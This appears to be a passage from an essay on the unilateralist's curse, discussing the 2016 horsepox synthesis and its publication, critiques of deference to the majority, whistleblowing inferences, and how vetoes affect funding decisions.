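In 2016 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made live horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. The same method could help someone make smallpox. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

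In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether making horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He argued that if 100 well-meaning scientists each consider making the virus, it will go unmade only if all 100 decide against it. Lentzos (2018) quotes this argument in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) report that they got their university's approval, commissioned a legal review and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. Evans also told a World Health Organization (WHO) working group in 2015 that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus. But the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, which included Evans, heard about the experiment only after it was finished. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist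 attending his first meeting of that committee, called the experiment "a unilateral act".

The most useful piece of information was that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample of horsepox, and knowing this required no expertise in biosecurity. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), Evans had known about the sample since 2014 and thought old restrictions on it might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine based on it. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said he didn't learn of the sample until February 2017 and wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known he could get a natural one. Evans thought they had discussed it and said the confusion was probably his fault. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that wider consultation at the design stage might have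 led the team to use the CDC's virus.

The curse fits the publication of the method better than the experiment itself. The model assumes many capable actors who care only about the common good, but few laboratories had the skill to make the virus, and Tonix had a commercial motive. Any journal, however, could publish the paper. Two leading journals rejected it, at least one noting that it would raise biosecurity concerns, before *PLOS One* accepted it. As Inglesby puts it, "it only requires one willing publication". If each journal has an 80% chance of rejecting a paper that it should reject, an author who tries three journals has a 49% chance of getting it published.

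The review at *PLOS One* was also narrow. Its committee of about half a dozen people discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and did not consult outside security experts. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a pox virologist who knew Evans well and sat on the same WHO committee. He told NPR that the journal's committee had enough expertise. Several outsiders wrote to the journal asking it not to publish, but one committee member saw their letters only a few days before the paper appeared. A committee that hears of another journal's security concerns has reason to look further, just as an officer does when he or she hears of another fund's refusal.

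It is still unclear whether publishing was a mistake. McFadden considered the technical advance fairly minor, and Thiel (2018) argued in *Synthetic viruses* that the paper did not greatly change the likelihood of someone recreating smallpox. Noyce and Evans say the work takes advanced training and equipment that few people have. Endy disagreed, saying the paper contained things he wouldn't know how to do, but he declined to name them to avoid drawing attention to them. The people who best understood the danger therefore couldn't make their full case in public.

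Lentzos concludes that decisions like this should be collective, and that researchers should have to prove their work isn't dangerous. The first proposal follows from the unilateralist's curse, but the second goes much further. Hardly any work on viruses, including work on vaccines, could pass such a test, so requiring it would block too much research instead of allowing too much.

### Have mavericks done more good than harm?

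Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may count against their principle. Much of what we now regard as progress began with people who ignored the majority, and it isn't clear that the world would be better if they had all conformed. In the working paper, they even described it as "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

They offer several replies. We may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. Humanity may also have been lucky, perhaps only once, since centuries of scientific risk-taking could amount to one large bet that paid off. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If we were lucky, we should conform more from now on, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing it could make things worse wherever people are still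 too deferential.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post by David Hornbein, argues that acting alone when others disagree is mostly good. It says people are discouraged from doing so because they follow the crowd, stay loyal to their friends, and fear losing money or promotion if they dissent. The post cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says the dangers there are already widely understood.

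These examples support Hornbein's argument less than they seem to. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's goals, so their disapproval was no evidence that she was wrong about how to achieve them. Petrov prevented an action instead of taking one. A commenter on the post notes that early inventions usually changed only the timing of a development, because somebody else would soon have made them, while some new technologies could do permanent damage. But Hornbein's main point holds for small, reversible projects. Another commenter offers a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

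Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions already deal with the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch them. Most start-ups fail, but society gains from having people try. Armstrong worries about the curse mainly where there is a small chance of extreme disaster, regulation is weak, or the technology is new, and he says future AI meets all three conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a case of this kind, in which an idealistic founder believes they have solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI, dismisses a few outside warnings and releases the system.

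By Armstrong's reasoning, an officer can give a researcher $25,000 for a first prototype even if two other funds have declined, as long as someone will check the prototype before its release. The release needs more agreement than the grant because there is no later stage at which to catch a mistake.

### Whose votes count

A vote avoids the unilateralist's curse only if the right people take part. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have stopped him, though the American public might have voted for the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include everyone the action affects, or everyone competent to judge it. A vote limited to those able to act may also be biased in favour of acting, because people who thought the idea was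 bad never acquired the means to carry it out.

A wider vote is difficult when the information is secret, since outsiders can't judge a secret without learning it. The working paper proposes that the insiders imagine what outsiders would decide if they knew. This is hard for people who have reasons to want a particular answer. The paper also points out that the principle would help any powerful group hold together, including a cartel of mafia bosses who sincerely believed they were serving the common good.

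How much a potential whistleblower can infer from colleagues' silence depends on why they are silent. Suppose an employee of an AI company and ten colleagues know about a hidden danger. The colleagues are afraid of losing their jobs, so each would stay silent 95% of the time if speaking out were right and 99% of the time if it were wrong. One colleague's silence then multiplies the odds that speaking out is wrong by only 1.04, and the silence of all ten multiplies them by about 1.5. It would be far stronger evidence if all ten felt free to speak and still advised against it. The employee can therefore learn more from one frank private conversation with a colleague than from the silence of all ten.

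### When anyone can say no

The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and too few good actions go ahead. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as a modern example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect an honest disagreement about what would help.

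The same numbers apply to vetoes, with the signs reversed. If five well-meaning people can each veto an action worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. Each should therefore be slower to object than if they were deciding alone. A veto changes the outcome only if the other four approved, so each person should assume they did and block the plan only if their own doubts are strong enough to outweigh those approvals. An objector who knows something the others don't can easily meet this standard, and should share that information.

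Whether a fund should give its reviewers a veto depends on how many other funds could pay for the same plan. If only one fund can, adding a second reviewer with a veto lowers the deception tool's expected value from 47 points to 43. If the researcher can apply to five funds with independent reviewers, and each fund pays only when both of its reviewers approve, the expected value rises from 40 points to 61. A good tool still gets funded 99% of the time, while a harmful one gets funded 18% of the time instead of 67%. A strict rule does little damage when a good applicant can try elsewhere, but a government agency that alone can approve a plan should be much more reluctant to let one reviewer stop it.

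A fund that is the only likely source of money could let any reviewer pause a plan but require a second objection to stop it. With five reviewers, this raises the expected value from 23 points to 51. At a closing rate of 10% a month, a one-week pause loses about one point and gives the objector time to show the others what they have missed.
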